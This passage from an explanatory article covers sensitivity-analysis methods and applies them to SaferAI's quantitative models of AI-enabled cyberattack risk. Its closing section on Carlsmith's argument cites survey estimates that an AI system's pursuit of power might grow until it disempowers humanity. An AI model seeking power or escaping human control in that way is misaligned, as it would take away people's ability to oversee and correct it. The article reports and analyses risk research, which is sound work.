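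They also applied the method to a gas turbine, where two inputs feed several components with opposite effects. Hotter gas improves the engine's performance but shortens the life of its blades, while more coolant does the reverse. Revenue is proportional to performance times blade life, so the effects partly offset each other. Analyzing the two components separately would miss this offset.

### Correlated inputs without a modelled cause

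Inputs can also move together for reasons the model doesn't include. An expert who thinks AI will transform cybercrime may give high estimates for the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. SaferAI preserves this pattern by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. But the simulation draws each factor separately within that expert's ranges, even though someone who is too cautious about one factor may be too cautious about the others.

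Analysts can still calculate Sobol indices for correlated inputs, but they cannot read an index as the percentage of variance that an input explains. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), this is because the underlying decomposition is no longer unique.

For example, if Y = X₁ + X₂ and both inputs are normal with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. Given X₁, the expected value of X₂ is 0.8 × X₁, so the expected value of Y is 1.8 × X₁, which has a variance of 3.24. The first-order index of X₁ is 3.24/3.6 = 0.9. Given X₂, the remaining variance of X₁ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the total index of X₁ is 0.36/3.6 = 0.1.

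| Measure | Value for each input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.9 | How much of the variance would disappear if we learned this input and used it to predict the other? |
| Total index | 0.1 | How much of the variance would remain if we already knew the other input? |
| Shapley effect | 0.5 | What share does the input get if we average over both orders of learning? |

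With independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index, so a total index below the first-order index is a warning sign that the inputs are dependent. If the correlation is real and not an artefact of how the experts answered, the first-order index is still the right guide to the value of studying one input. Measuring either X₁ or X₂ would then remove most of the uncertainty, and measuring both would be wasteful.

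When inputs are correlated, the total index is an unreliable guide to which ones can be fixed. X₁ has a total index of only 0.1, but if the analyst sets it to its mean and leaves X₂ alone, the variance of Y falls from 3.6 to 1, a loss of 72%. To keep 90% of the variance, the analyst has to replace X₁ with its prediction from X₂. Fixing both inputs because both have low total indices would remove all of the variance.

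The swapping method also fails when inputs are correlated. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) replaces it with conditional sampling, which draws the new values from their distribution given the values that stay in place. This is easy for correlated normal inputs but much harder for a set of expert answers.

Grouping correlated inputs often avoids these difficulties. If the number of attackers and their attempts are correlated with each other but not with the damage, the analyst can treat them as one group. That group is independent of the damage, so the indices for both have their usual meaning. The analyst can no longer divide the group's contribution between its two inputs, but the correlation had already made that division ambiguous.

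### Shapley effects

Readers often want percentages that add up to 100, even for correlated inputs. Shapley effects provide them by dividing the variance of the output among the inputs, just as the Shapley value from game theory divides a team's winnings among its members. The statistician Art Owen proposed applying the Shapley value to variance in 2014, and Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum developed the method for dependent inputs in 2016, naming the results Shapley effects.

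An input's Shapley effect is the additional share of the output variance it explains beyond the inputs already known, averaged over all possible orders of learning the inputs. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, X₁ explains 0.9 of the variance if it is learned first and adds 0.1 if it is learned second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, when inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect simplifies to its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. In the running example, this gives 16% for N, 28% for p and 56% for H. Unlike the total indices, these add up to 100%, so they are a reasonable choice for a pie chart.

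Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software samples some of the orders at random. The 2020 algorithm needs d + 1 model runs for each sampled order, where d is the number of inputs, so ten inputs and 10,000 orders require 110,000 runs. It can handle dependent inputs with the same number of runs if the analyst can draw some inputs conditional on the others.

Shapley effects can give credit to an input that does not appear in the formula, which is a known flaw. Suppose the risk figure depends only on the number of attacks, but the analyst also lists the number of news reports about attacks, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If both are normal and the relationship is linear, learning the number of news reports first explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and learning it second explains nothing. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 32%, which leaves 68% for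 the number of attacks. A near-perfect copy of an input would take almost half of that input's credit.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. News reports carry information about the number of attacks and may be easier to count than the attacks themselves. But changing the number of reports would not change the risk, so the 32% is useless for choosing a safeguard. Reporting the total index next to the Shapley effect exposes the problem, because the total index of the news reports is zero. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) likewise compares Shapley effects with a pair of indices, one that includes what an input reveals about the others and one that excludes it.

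There is also no way to check that a Shapley effect is an input's true share. According to the 2021 paper, each increase in explained variance mixes the input's own effect with interactions and the effects of dependence, and no unique decomposition can separate them. Treating all orders equally is a convention, though a sensible one when a report needs a single set of percentages.

### What a copula adds and what it costs

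All of these calculations require a joint distribution of the inputs. A copula creates one by linking the inputs' separate distributions without changing them. With the common Gaussian copula, the computer makes correlated normal draws, one for each input, converts each draw to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the input's own distribution.

The running example shows how much the correlation between two inputs can matter. Attackers may make more attempts when each success brings in more money, which would make N and H positively correlated. Heavy losses may instead lead firms to improve their defences, which would discourage attempts and make the correlation negative. The following calculation changes only the correlation between the logarithms of N and H and keeps the distributions of N, p and H the same.

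| Correlation | Mean loss | Standard deviation | First-order index of N | First-order index of p | First-order index of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $36 million | $56 million | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0 | $47 million | $100 million | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | $60 million | $172 million | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

H keeps the largest first-order index throughout, but the order of N and p depends on the correlation. At −0.5, learning N does not reduce uncertainty in the risk estimate on average, because more attempts imply a proportionally smaller expected loss per success. At 0.5, N matters more than p because it also provides information about H. Researchers who assume the inputs are independent could therefore rank the wrong one second.

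In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend representing causes of dependence, such as attackers' skill, with a common parent, meaning a shared input higher up in the network. They mention copulas for dependence without an identifiable cause, but leave them out of their cyber models "for simplicity". They also acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of actors varies with the probability of success.

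Simplicity is a good reason to leave out correlations between inputs. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, so a full Gaussian copula would need 45 correlations on top of the 50 estimates that each expert already gives for the ransomware scenario. If the correlations changed with the AI system's capability, five levels would require 225. Experts find correlations hard to judge, and an expert's answers can be inconsistent, for instance if they say that A moves closely with B and B with C, but A moves against C. The choice of copula also matters, because two copulas with the same correlation can give different probabilities of extreme values occurring together, and these extreme combinations account for much of the mean loss.

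However, assuming independence sets all 45 correlations to exactly zero, which removed two thirds of the variance in the five-step example. An easier approach is to choose the two or three pairs of inputs with the strongest reasons for dependence and repeat the analysis with correlations such as −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the leading inputs stay the same, the analyst can reasonably keep the simple model and report the range of results. If they change, the correlation is an important uncertain input and is worth asking the experts to estimate.

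When the common cause is known, modelling it is usually better than using a copula. A copula with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the five attack steps would reproduce the correct variance of 2.70. But it would give each step a Shapley effect of 20%, so readers would not learn that 83% of the uncertainty comes from one error in the capability estimate.

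## Why the ranking changes with the scale and the measure

In the running example, R = N × p × H, the loss per success, H, has the largest Sobol index when the analyst measures the output in dollars. If the analyst takes the logarithm of every simulated loss, the probability of success, p, ranks above H, even though the inputs are the same and both calculations are exact. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) gives the general rule that Sobol indices stay the same only if the analyst multiplies the output by a constant or adds a constant to it, as when converting dollars to millions of dollars.

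### Dollars and factors

On a log scale, R becomes the sum of ln N, ln p and ln H, so the inputs don't interact and each input's share is its own log variance divided by the total. The log variances of N and H are 0.25 and 1.00. For a Beta(1,3) distribution, the variance of ln p is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9, or 1.36.

| Input | First-order index in dollars | Log variance | Share on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
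| N, attempts per year | 0.06 | 0.25 | 10% |
| p, probability of success | 0.13 | 1.36 | 52% |
| H, loss per success | 0.37 | 1.00 | 38% |

The ranking reverses because the two distributions have different shapes. At its 99th percentile, H is 10 times its median, while p is only 3.8 times its median because p cannot exceed 1. At the 1st percentile, H is 1/10 of its median and p is 1/62 of its median. H can therefore raise the loss much more than p can, but lower it much less.

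Variance in dollars depends mostly on how far the inputs push R upward. The mean of R is $47 million, so no draw can fall more than $47 million below it, but a draw of $400 million lies $353 million above it. On the log scale, a loss that is too low by a factor of 60 counts as much as one that is too high by the same factor.

The log ranking is sensitive to values of p that hardly affect the risk. Only 3% of the distribution of p lies below 1%, but that part contributes a third of the variance of log p. Raising every value below 2% to exactly 2% cuts this variance from 1.36 to 0.99, and H moves just ahead of p, but the mean loss rises by only 0.2%. An expert who thinks most attempts fail may never have considered whether the true success rate could be one in 500. In that case, the lower tail comes from the analyst's choice of a beta distribution.

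*Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Becker, 2014) raises the same objection for models of radioactive waste repositories. On a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold change in a harmless radiation dose would count as much as one near the permitted limit. The logarithm is also undefined when the output is zero, as it was in about five of every six runs of one of Becker's models.

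He therefore tested transformations that treat low and high values differently. One replaces the output y with log₂(1 + y/a), where a is a threshold for relevance. This is nearly proportional to y when y is far below a, so small values stay small, and it behaves like a logarithm when y is far above a, which restrains the extremes. The analyst has to justify the threshold, but readers can challenge a stated threshold more easily than a lower tail that affects the ranking by accident.

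The dollar scale is right when someone will add the losses to other losses or compare them with costs. On this scale, the top-ranked input is the one that, if known, would most reduce the expected squared error in dollars. The log scale is better for asking how many times too high or too low the estimate might be, which is often what people want to know when a figure is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

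Nuclear engineers have long used both the original and logarithmic scales. A fault tree traces a plant's failure back to combinations of smaller failures. *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* (Iman and Hora, 1990) compared three measures for such trees, based on the variance of the failure frequency, the variance of its logarithm, and shifts in the frequency's percentiles, and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

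If every input is lognormal, the analyst can convert between the scales. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, give a formula that simplifies to

Sᵢ = (exp(σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(σ²) − 1)

Here σᵢ² is the log variance of input i and σ² is the total. The formula does not work for the running example, because p is not lognormal. It would give first-order indices of 0.23 for p and 0.14 for H, but the correct indices on the dollar scale are 0.13 and 0.37.

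### When a few draws decide the variance

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate averages or variances. In the running example, the largest 1% of draws, those above about $430 million, contribute roughly 65% of the variance of R. With 1,000 draws, the indices would depend largely on about ten of them.

In Becker's model of a repository for high-level waste, 25 of 3,000 runs accounted for half the variance of the peak dose. The most important input was the volume of a brine pocket in the salt, but its sensitivity index fell below 0.04 for part of the simulated period. After any of his three transformations, the index stayed between 0.32 and 0.44 during that part. In a second repository model, the leading input changed from the rate at which the rock closes in on the waste to the initial permeability of a seal.

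Becker considers the transformed results more reliable, partly because they agree with those from regression. That agreement is weak evidence about the original scale, because the transformation also changes what is being measured. The transformation also did not remove the sampling error. In the second model, the results from three random samples remained about as far apart as before, except in the early years.

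Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives the example Y = exp(X₁ + 2X₂), where both inputs are standard normal. The exact first-order indices for X₁ and X₂ are 0.012 and 0.364, but his estimates from the raw output did not converge. His estimates from the logarithm of the output converged, but to the log-scale indices of 0.2 and 0.8. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, also found that transformations can make estimates converge when nothing else does, but they warn that the results may mislead if the sensitivity measure depends on the scale.

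Some distributions have no finite variance. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability of a loss larger than h is (h₀/h)^α, where h₀ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the Sobol indices of the dollar loss do not exist. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. If α is between 2 and 4, the indices exist, but the estimated variance converges more slowly than usual as the sample grows.

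The logarithm of a Pareto loss always has a finite variance, 1/α². If the analyst replaces the lognormal distribution of H with a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the variance in dollars becomes infinite, but H's log variance falls from 1.00 to 0.44 and its share on the log scale falls from 38% to 22%. Someone who looked only at the log scale would conclude that H had become less important.

Real losses have an upper limit, so an analyst might cap the distribution. This makes the variance finite, but the indices then depend on the cap. With α = 1.5 and a cap at 100 times the smallest loss, p has a first-order index of 0.09. Raising the cap to 10,000 times the smallest loss reduces that index to 0.009, although it increases the mean loss by only 10%.

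Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a fat tail and suggest modelling that tail separately. H in the running example is an average, but uncertainty about it is related to the spread of individual losses. The mean of a Pareto distribution with smallest loss h₀ and exponent α is h₀ × α/(α − 1), which is 3h₀ if α is 1.5 and 11h₀ if α is 1.1. Experts who give appreciable weight to values of α near 1 therefore also have heavy-tailed uncertainty about the average.

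Software will print indices even when the variance is infinite, because every finite sample has a variance. Several checks can expose the problem:

- Repeat the analysis with a different random seed. If the leading inputs change places, the sample is too small or the variance may not exist.
- Run ten times as many draws. An existing variance should settle down, while for a Pareto loss with α = 1.5 the sample variance typically about doubles.
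- Delete the largest few draws and recalculate. A large change in the indices means that those draws decided the ranking.
- Look for estimates well outside the range from 0 to 1, or for a first-order index clearly above the total index when the inputs are independent.

More draws help if the variance is finite. If it isn't, the analyst needs a defensible cap or a measure that does not depend on the variance.

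### The delta index

Borgonovo (2007), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, proposed comparing whole distributions. The density of the output is a curve whose area over any interval equals the probability of that interval. Learning an input changes this curve. Let f(r) be the density of the risk figure before anyone learns input Xᵢ, and f(r | Xᵢ) the density afterwards. The delta index is half the expected area between the two curves:

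δᵢ = ½ × E[∫ |f(r) − f(r | Xᵢ)| dr]

The expectation is an average over the possible values of Xᵢ. Half the area is 0 if the two curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. This half-area equals the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. A delta index of 0.3 therefore means that learning the input's value would, on average, change the probability of the most affected event by 30 percentage points.

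The delta index is the same whether losses are measured in dollars or log dollars. Taking logarithms stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and compresses others, but the height of each density curve adjusts to keep the probability of every interval the same, so the area between the curves doesn't change. This holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the losses.

In the running example, the delta index is about 0.11 for N and about 0.29 for both p and H. The tie is plausible because the ranking of p and H reverses between the scales. Even an extreme input value cannot move the density by more than 1, so neither the upper tail of H nor the lower tail of p can dominate.

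These values add up to about 0.7. All the inputs together always have a delta index of 1, because learning them reduces the distribution to a single point, but the separate indices need not add up to anything in particular. In their analysis of products of lognormal inputs with log standard deviations of 1, Borgonovo and colleagues obtained these values:

| Number of equal inputs | Delta index of each | Sum of delta indices | First-order index of each, on the original scale |
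|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.61 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.67 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 3.2 | practically 0 |

A delta index of 0.2 does not mean that an input accounts for 20% of the uncertainty. Delta indices also make inputs look more alike than shares of variance do. If the logarithm of the output is normal and a lognormal input contributes a small share s of that logarithm's variance, the input's delta index is about √s/π. An input with 1% of the log variance therefore has a delta index of 0.032, and one with 0.01% has a delta index of 0.0032, so a hundredfold difference in variance share becomes a tenfold difference in the delta index.

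*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) reports first-order indices of about 70%, 10% and 5% for the top three inputs of a ten-input model of metal strength. The delta indices of these three inputs were much closer together, and the second and third inputs changed places. The same two inputs were unimportant by both measures.

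Borgonovo found similar agreement about the less important inputs in a fault tree with seven inputs. The delta and total indices ranked the same four inputs last, with two of them swapped, but they ranked each of the top three differently. He attributes the disagreement to the difference between the measures. But the top three delta indices were close (0.20, 0.18 and 0.17), and he used samples of 1,000 draws, so estimation error may account for some of the disagreement.

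An input that changes the spread of the output but not its average has a first-order index of zero and a positive delta index. Borgonovo's test function has such an input, with a delta index of 0.28. The delta index is useful if the reader cares about any change in the output distribution. It is less suited to showing how far a measurement would narrow that distribution, because it does not distinguish narrowing from shifting or widening.

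### Estimating delta from a finite sample

The analyst can estimate delta from the same slices that give a first-order index from an ordinary simulation. For each slice, the analyst estimates the density of the output and takes half the area between that density and the density for all the draws. Delta is the average of these values over the slices.

The estimate tends to be too high for unimportant inputs. Even if an input has no effect, each slice's density will differ from the overall density by chance because the slice is a small sample. The formula takes absolute differences, so these errors cannot cancel out. If the analyst cuts 5,000 draws into 50 slices of 100 and uses a histogram with 20 equally likely bins, an input with no effect would get a delta index of about 0.17, more than the true value for N. With 500,000 draws, it would be about 0.017. The inflation is smaller for influential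 inputs because the real differences outweigh the random ones.

Shuffling one input's values among the draws destroys any connection with the output, so recalculating delta afterwards shows how large an index noise alone can produce. Indices close to this level are not evidence that an input matters, and their order means little.

Many analysts use kernel density estimation instead of a histogram. It replaces each draw with a small bell curve and adds up the curves. The width of these curves, called the bandwidth, determines how much detail the estimate shows. Murray and colleagues set it with Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the output by n^(−1/5), where n is the number of draws.

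For 10,000 draws of R in dollars, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about $16 million. The median loss is $18 million, so the smoothing would blur the lower half of the distribution and put some probability on negative losses. In Plischke's example, the kernel estimate failed on the raw output. On the log scale, the same rule gives a much more reasonable bandwidth of 0.26, or a factor of about 1.3. Because the true delta index is the same on both scales, the analyst can estimate it from log losses and report it for dollar losses, which is not possible with Sobol indices.

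A surrogate model can help when only a limited number of runs is practical. For the metal strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim estimated delta with roughly ten times the accuracy by fitting a surrogate first, compared with estimating it directly from the same number of runs.

### Measures aimed at a threshold or the tail

Sometimes all that matters is whether the loss exceeds a set amount, such as an insurer's reserves or a regulator's limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may want the probability that harm exceeds a given level rather than an expected value. The analyst can then replace each simulated loss with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and calculate the sensitivity indices for this new output. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) uses the term "target indices" for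 delta-type indices of this kind.

For a threshold t, the first-order index is

Var(P(R > t | Xᵢ)) / [P(R > t) × (1 − P(R > t))]

The numerator measures how much the probability of exceeding the threshold varies with the input. The denominator is the variance of an output that is either 0 or 1. In the running example, which input ranks first depends on the threshold.

| Threshold for R | Probability of exceeding it | Index of N | Index of p | Index of H |
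|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 79% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| $100 million | 11% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The loss usually exceeds $5 million unless attacks almost never succeed, so p ranks first at that threshold. A loss above $100 million usually requires a high loss per success, so H ranks first there. Both thresholds apply to the expected annual loss, not to next year's actual loss.

With only two possible outcomes, the delta index is how much learning an input's value would, on average, change the probability of a loss above $100 million. The change is about 6 percentage points for N, 9 for p and 12 for H.

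Threshold indices exist unless the outcome is certain, and they can usually be calculated from the stored draws. They count all losses above the threshold equally, so a single enormous loss can't dominate the result, but a loss of $101 million also counts the same as one of $10 billion. They become unreliable if the event is very rare, because 10,000 draws contain only about ten cases of an event with a probability of 0.1%.

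An analyst can look at the tail more directly by comparing the inputs in the worst draws with those in all draws. Among draws above $100 million, the geometric mean of H is about $3.5 million, compared with $1 million across all draws. The geometric mean of N is 137 attempts, compared with 100, and the average probability of success is 44%, compared with 25%. Experts can then check whether this combination is plausible, although the comparison does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from each input.

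Another option is to rank the inputs by their effect on a high percentile of R. The 95th percentile is about $180 million. It falls to $153 million if the analyst fixes N at its median, $130 million if p is fixed, and $84 million if H is fixed. Other fixed values would give different results, so a full analysis repeats the calculation for values across each input's distribution.

Before seeing the rankings, the analyst should choose among these measures based on what the reader needs to know.

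| Question | Scale | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which input, once known, would most reduce the squared error in dollars? | Dollars, if the variance is finite | First-order index |
| Which independent inputs can be fixed with little loss of variance in dollars? | Dollars, if the variance is finite | Total index |
| Which input contributes most to the factor by which the estimate may be wrong? | Logarithm, if there are no zeros and the lower tails are credible | Share of the log variance |
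| Which input, once known, would most change the distribution as a whole? | Either, with the same true value | Delta index |
| Which input most affects the probability of exceeding a limit? | 1 above the limit, 0 otherwise | First-order or delta index |
| Which input most affects the size of a very bad outcome? | Dollars, at a high percentile | Change in that percentile |

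## What published risk models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray and colleagues calculated delta indices for the four main risk factors in SaferAI's nine cyber models: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per attack. They repeated the calculation for several levels of AI capability, including the best systems of late 2025 and a hypothetical system that solves every task on both benchmarks. They report that no single factor explains the distribution of total risk, and conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

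### Do the four factors contribute equally?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the finding. Suppose the risk figure is the product of four independent lognormal factors, where one accounts for 90% of the log variance and the other three split the remaining 10% equally. The dominant factor then has a delta index of about 0.62, and the others have about 0.06 each. The dominant factor doesn't explain the whole distribution, which would require a delta index of 1, but the contributions are still far from similar.

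Inputs with fairly close delta indices can also contribute very different amounts of variance, because the index grows roughly with the square root of an input's share of the variance. For the small-company ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues list the 5th and 95th percentiles of every factor across 100,000 draws from their simulated experts, which allows a rough check. If a factor is roughly lognormal, its log standard deviation is the logarithm of the ratio between those percentiles, divided by 3.29. The square of that is the factor's contribution to the log variance.

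| Risk factor | 95th percentile divided by 5th, AI of late 2025 | Share of log variance | Implied delta index | 95th divided by 5th, benchmarks solved | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 34 | 45% | 0.28 | 13 | 33% |
| Number of actors | 16 | 27% | 0.19 | 12 | 31% |
| Attempts per actor | 8 | 16% | 0.14 | 10 | 26% |
| Recovery cost per attack | 7 | 13% | 0.12 | 4 | 10% |

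Recovery cost is used here in place of damage per attack because it makes up most of that damage. With the AI of late 2025, the four contributions add up to a log variance of 2.60. The published range for total risk, from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, implies 2.59. The close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the lognormal approximation is adequate here and that dependence between the factors adds little to the variance.

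For late-2025 AI, the probability of success contributes about three and a half times as much as the recovery cost. Once the benchmarks are solved, the first three factors contribute similar amounts, and the recovery cost contributes less. "Similar" is therefore a fair description of only three factors, at one capability level in one scenario, based on estimates from simulated experts.

The probability of success also ranks first partly because it is the product of nine uncertain steps. Applying the same shortcut to each step gives 0.46 for execution, 0.26 for initial access, 0.25 for privilege escalation and 0.07 for the other six together. The number of actors contributes 0.70, the attempts per actor 0.41 and the recovery cost 0.33. An analyst who lists the steps separately would put the number of actors first and execution second. Both rankings are valid, but the probability of success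 is calculated inside the chain, so analysts can study it only by studying its steps.

The step contributions also offer some support for SaferAI's 85% cutoff, because the four steps it excluded contribute less than 1% of the log variance. However, that figure covers only the uncertainty in the steps' baseline values, not how much AI might change those values.

Murray and colleagues also report that the variance of total risk grows with AI capability in almost every model. In the ransomware table, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles widens from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio between them falls from about 200 to about 96, so relative uncertainty decreases. Most of that fall comes from the probability of success. AI makes its low values less plausible, and its high values are already near their ceiling, so its range shrinks.

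These results all hold the capability score fixed, so they can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the score itself. There is indirect evidence about which of the two benchmarks matters more, because the human experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues think BountyBench may be more relevant to its risk factors, in which case an error in its score would move the risk figure more than an error in the Cybench score. Alternatively, the steeper rise might be an effect of task selection, since the five tasks they chose from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty.

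### Where human and simulated experts part ways

The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, but this doesn't show that quantities dominate the uncertainty of the risk figure, because the chain contains more probabilities than quantities. Six independent steps, each uncertain by a factor of 1.35, contribute as much log variance as one quantity uncertain by a factor of 2.1. The probability of success could therefore be the largest source of uncertainty even if experts disagreed more about each quantity than about any single step.

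The gap between human and simulated experts is better evidence that the quantities matter. Simulated probabilities were always within 15% of the human ones, while simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Underestimating all six probabilities by 15% would make the risk figure too low by a factor of 2.7, while underestimating three quantities by 70% would make it too low by a factor of 37. These are extreme cases, but they explain how Murray and colleagues could find close agreement on the steps of the attack and still get estimates of the total increase in risk that differed by more than a factor of ten.

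Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no verifiable data link benchmark scores to changes in the risk factors. The simulated estimates resemble those of the more conservative human experts, so they are not absurd. But they are less consistent than the human estimates in that the simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said the system could also solve all the easier ones.

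Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have reacted to how relevant a task was to the attack step, or that its judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. The human experts may also have looked more consistent than they were, because seeing all the tasks side by side could have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

The two groups also differ in the tails. For the human experts, a minority of very high draws pulls the mean total risk above the 75th percentile. The tail gets heavier as AI capability increases, which fits the experts' comments that it is difficult to judge systems that don't exist yet. The simulated distributions don't show this trend and are more concentrated around the median.

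This makes the uncertainty rankings less reliable for the eight scenarios that only simulated experts estimated. If their ranges for quantities are too narrow, the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage all account for more of the uncertainty than the rankings show. In the ransomware scenario, the number of actors would contribute as much uncertainty as the probability of success if its log standard deviation were only about 30% larger.

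### Uplift and bottlenecks

SaferAI has also published rankings of the factors by how much they contribute to uplift and of the attack steps by how often they stop an attacker, but neither ranking measures uncertainty.

To attribute uplift, Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the change in the logarithm of the risk figure. In a product, the order in which the factors change makes no difference on a log scale, so the value for each factor is simply

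ln(mean with AI / mean without AI)

They then divide each logarithm by the sum of the absolute values to get percentages. In the ransomware illustration, AI multiplied the attempts per gang by 1.25 and the probability of success by 2.5. The logarithms of these factors are 0.22 and 0.92, so the attempts account for 20% of the uplift and the probability of success for 80%. The damage per success accounts for none of the uplift because AI does not change it, even if it is the most uncertain number in the chain.

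No factor ranked first in all nine scenarios. A factor could account for most of the uplift in one scenario and have a negative value in another. The number of attempts per actor never ranked first. The simulated experts explained that more attempts would expose attackers to the police and that many groups lack the infrastructure to make them. With the AI of late 2025, estimated total risk rose in seven scenarios but fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies.

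Some of the negative values probably come from the width of the ranges rather than a belief that AI hinders attackers. The baseline for the number of ransomware groups has a best guess of 10 but a mean of about 18. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 12, with a symmetric range from 8 to 16. The mean is then 12, and the formula gives ln(12/18), or −0.41, so the number of groups appears to reduce the risk even though the best guess has gone up. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for the falls in estimated risk. Their simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, and the simulated experts also thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

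To identify bottlenecks, SaferAI measures the surprisal of each attack step, ln(1/p), where p is the step's probability of success. A step's share is its surprisal divided by the total for all steps. A step that always succeeds has a surprisal of zero, and the less often a step succeeds, the larger its share. The table below compares the three measures for five steps of the ransomware attack.

| Attack step | Surprisal without AI | Change in log probability with AI | Contribution to log variance with AI |
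|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Initial access | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Lateral movement | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Impact | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first two columns use the best guesses without AI and the peaks of the simulated distributions for late-2025 AI. SaferAI's own attribution uses means, so its values would differ. The last column uses the same percentiles as before.

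Execution comes first on every measure. The order of lateral movement and privilege escalation depends on the measure. By the best guesses, attackers fail slightly more often at lateral movement (moving between machines) than at privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), but lateral movement contributes only a sixth as much uncertainty because its range is much narrower. A company choosing which step to defend could therefore reasonably pick a different one from a researcher choosing which to study.

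Even the bottleneck ranking depends on whether the analyst uses best guesses or means. The best guess for privilege escalation is 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%. A Beta(3,2) distribution fits that range almost exactly, but its mean is only 60%. Lateral movement has a symmetric range around 65%, so its mean is about 65%. Switching from best guesses to means therefore makes privilege escalation the tighter bottleneck instead of lateral movement.

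SaferAI's results from the human experts have the same order without AI and the reverse order with the AI of late 2025. In these results, much of the rise in the probability of success comes from privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) and little from lateral movement (moving between machines). This is consistent with the reversed order, because AI helped most with privilege escalation and so made lateral movement the harder step.

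Other researchers define a bottleneck by the resources it takes. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attacker's total resources, and then measured how far AI reduces the resources those steps need. By this definition, a step that takes months but nearly always works is a bottleneck, even though it has almost no surprisal. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they expect them to apply to more kinds of risk, but resource use may be the better guide to how many more attacks AI would make worthwhile.

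These rankings don't conflict, because one measures uplift and the other measures uncertainty. If every expert agreed that AI triples the number of attempts, that factor would have a large uplift and no uncertainty. If half the experts expected AI to double the number and the rest expected AI to halve it, the average change could be small while the uncertainty was large.

### Other AI risk models

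In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones and multiplied them to get about 5%. In 2022 a health economist modeled the uncertainty in a version of this chain. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

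Without uncertainty, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. In the simulation, about half of the draws were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The headline result, a geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%. The ordinary average, the one to use for an expected probability, was much higher. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers because it is based on logarithms. The economist replaced answers of 0% with 1%. Replacing them with 0.1% would have lowered the headline result by about 5% for each such answer.

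To find out which steps mattered, he compared the answers behind the draws below 3% with those behind the draws above 35%. If a step's answers look the same in both sets, learning more about that step won't help show whether the risk is low or high. For an AI system acting outside human control, the most informative step was whether its pursuit of power would grow until it disempowered humanity. Self-described experts put the probability of this at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at roughly one in two. This difference explained almost all of the gap between the experts' overall risk estimates and everyone else's.

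Two separate comparisons therefore point to the same step, which is mildly persuasive. But the method only ranks the steps and doesn't estimate how much of the variance each one contributes. Unlike SaferAI's simulation, it also mixes different people's answers within each draw, so a respondent who was pessimistic about every step is never represented as consistently pessimistic.

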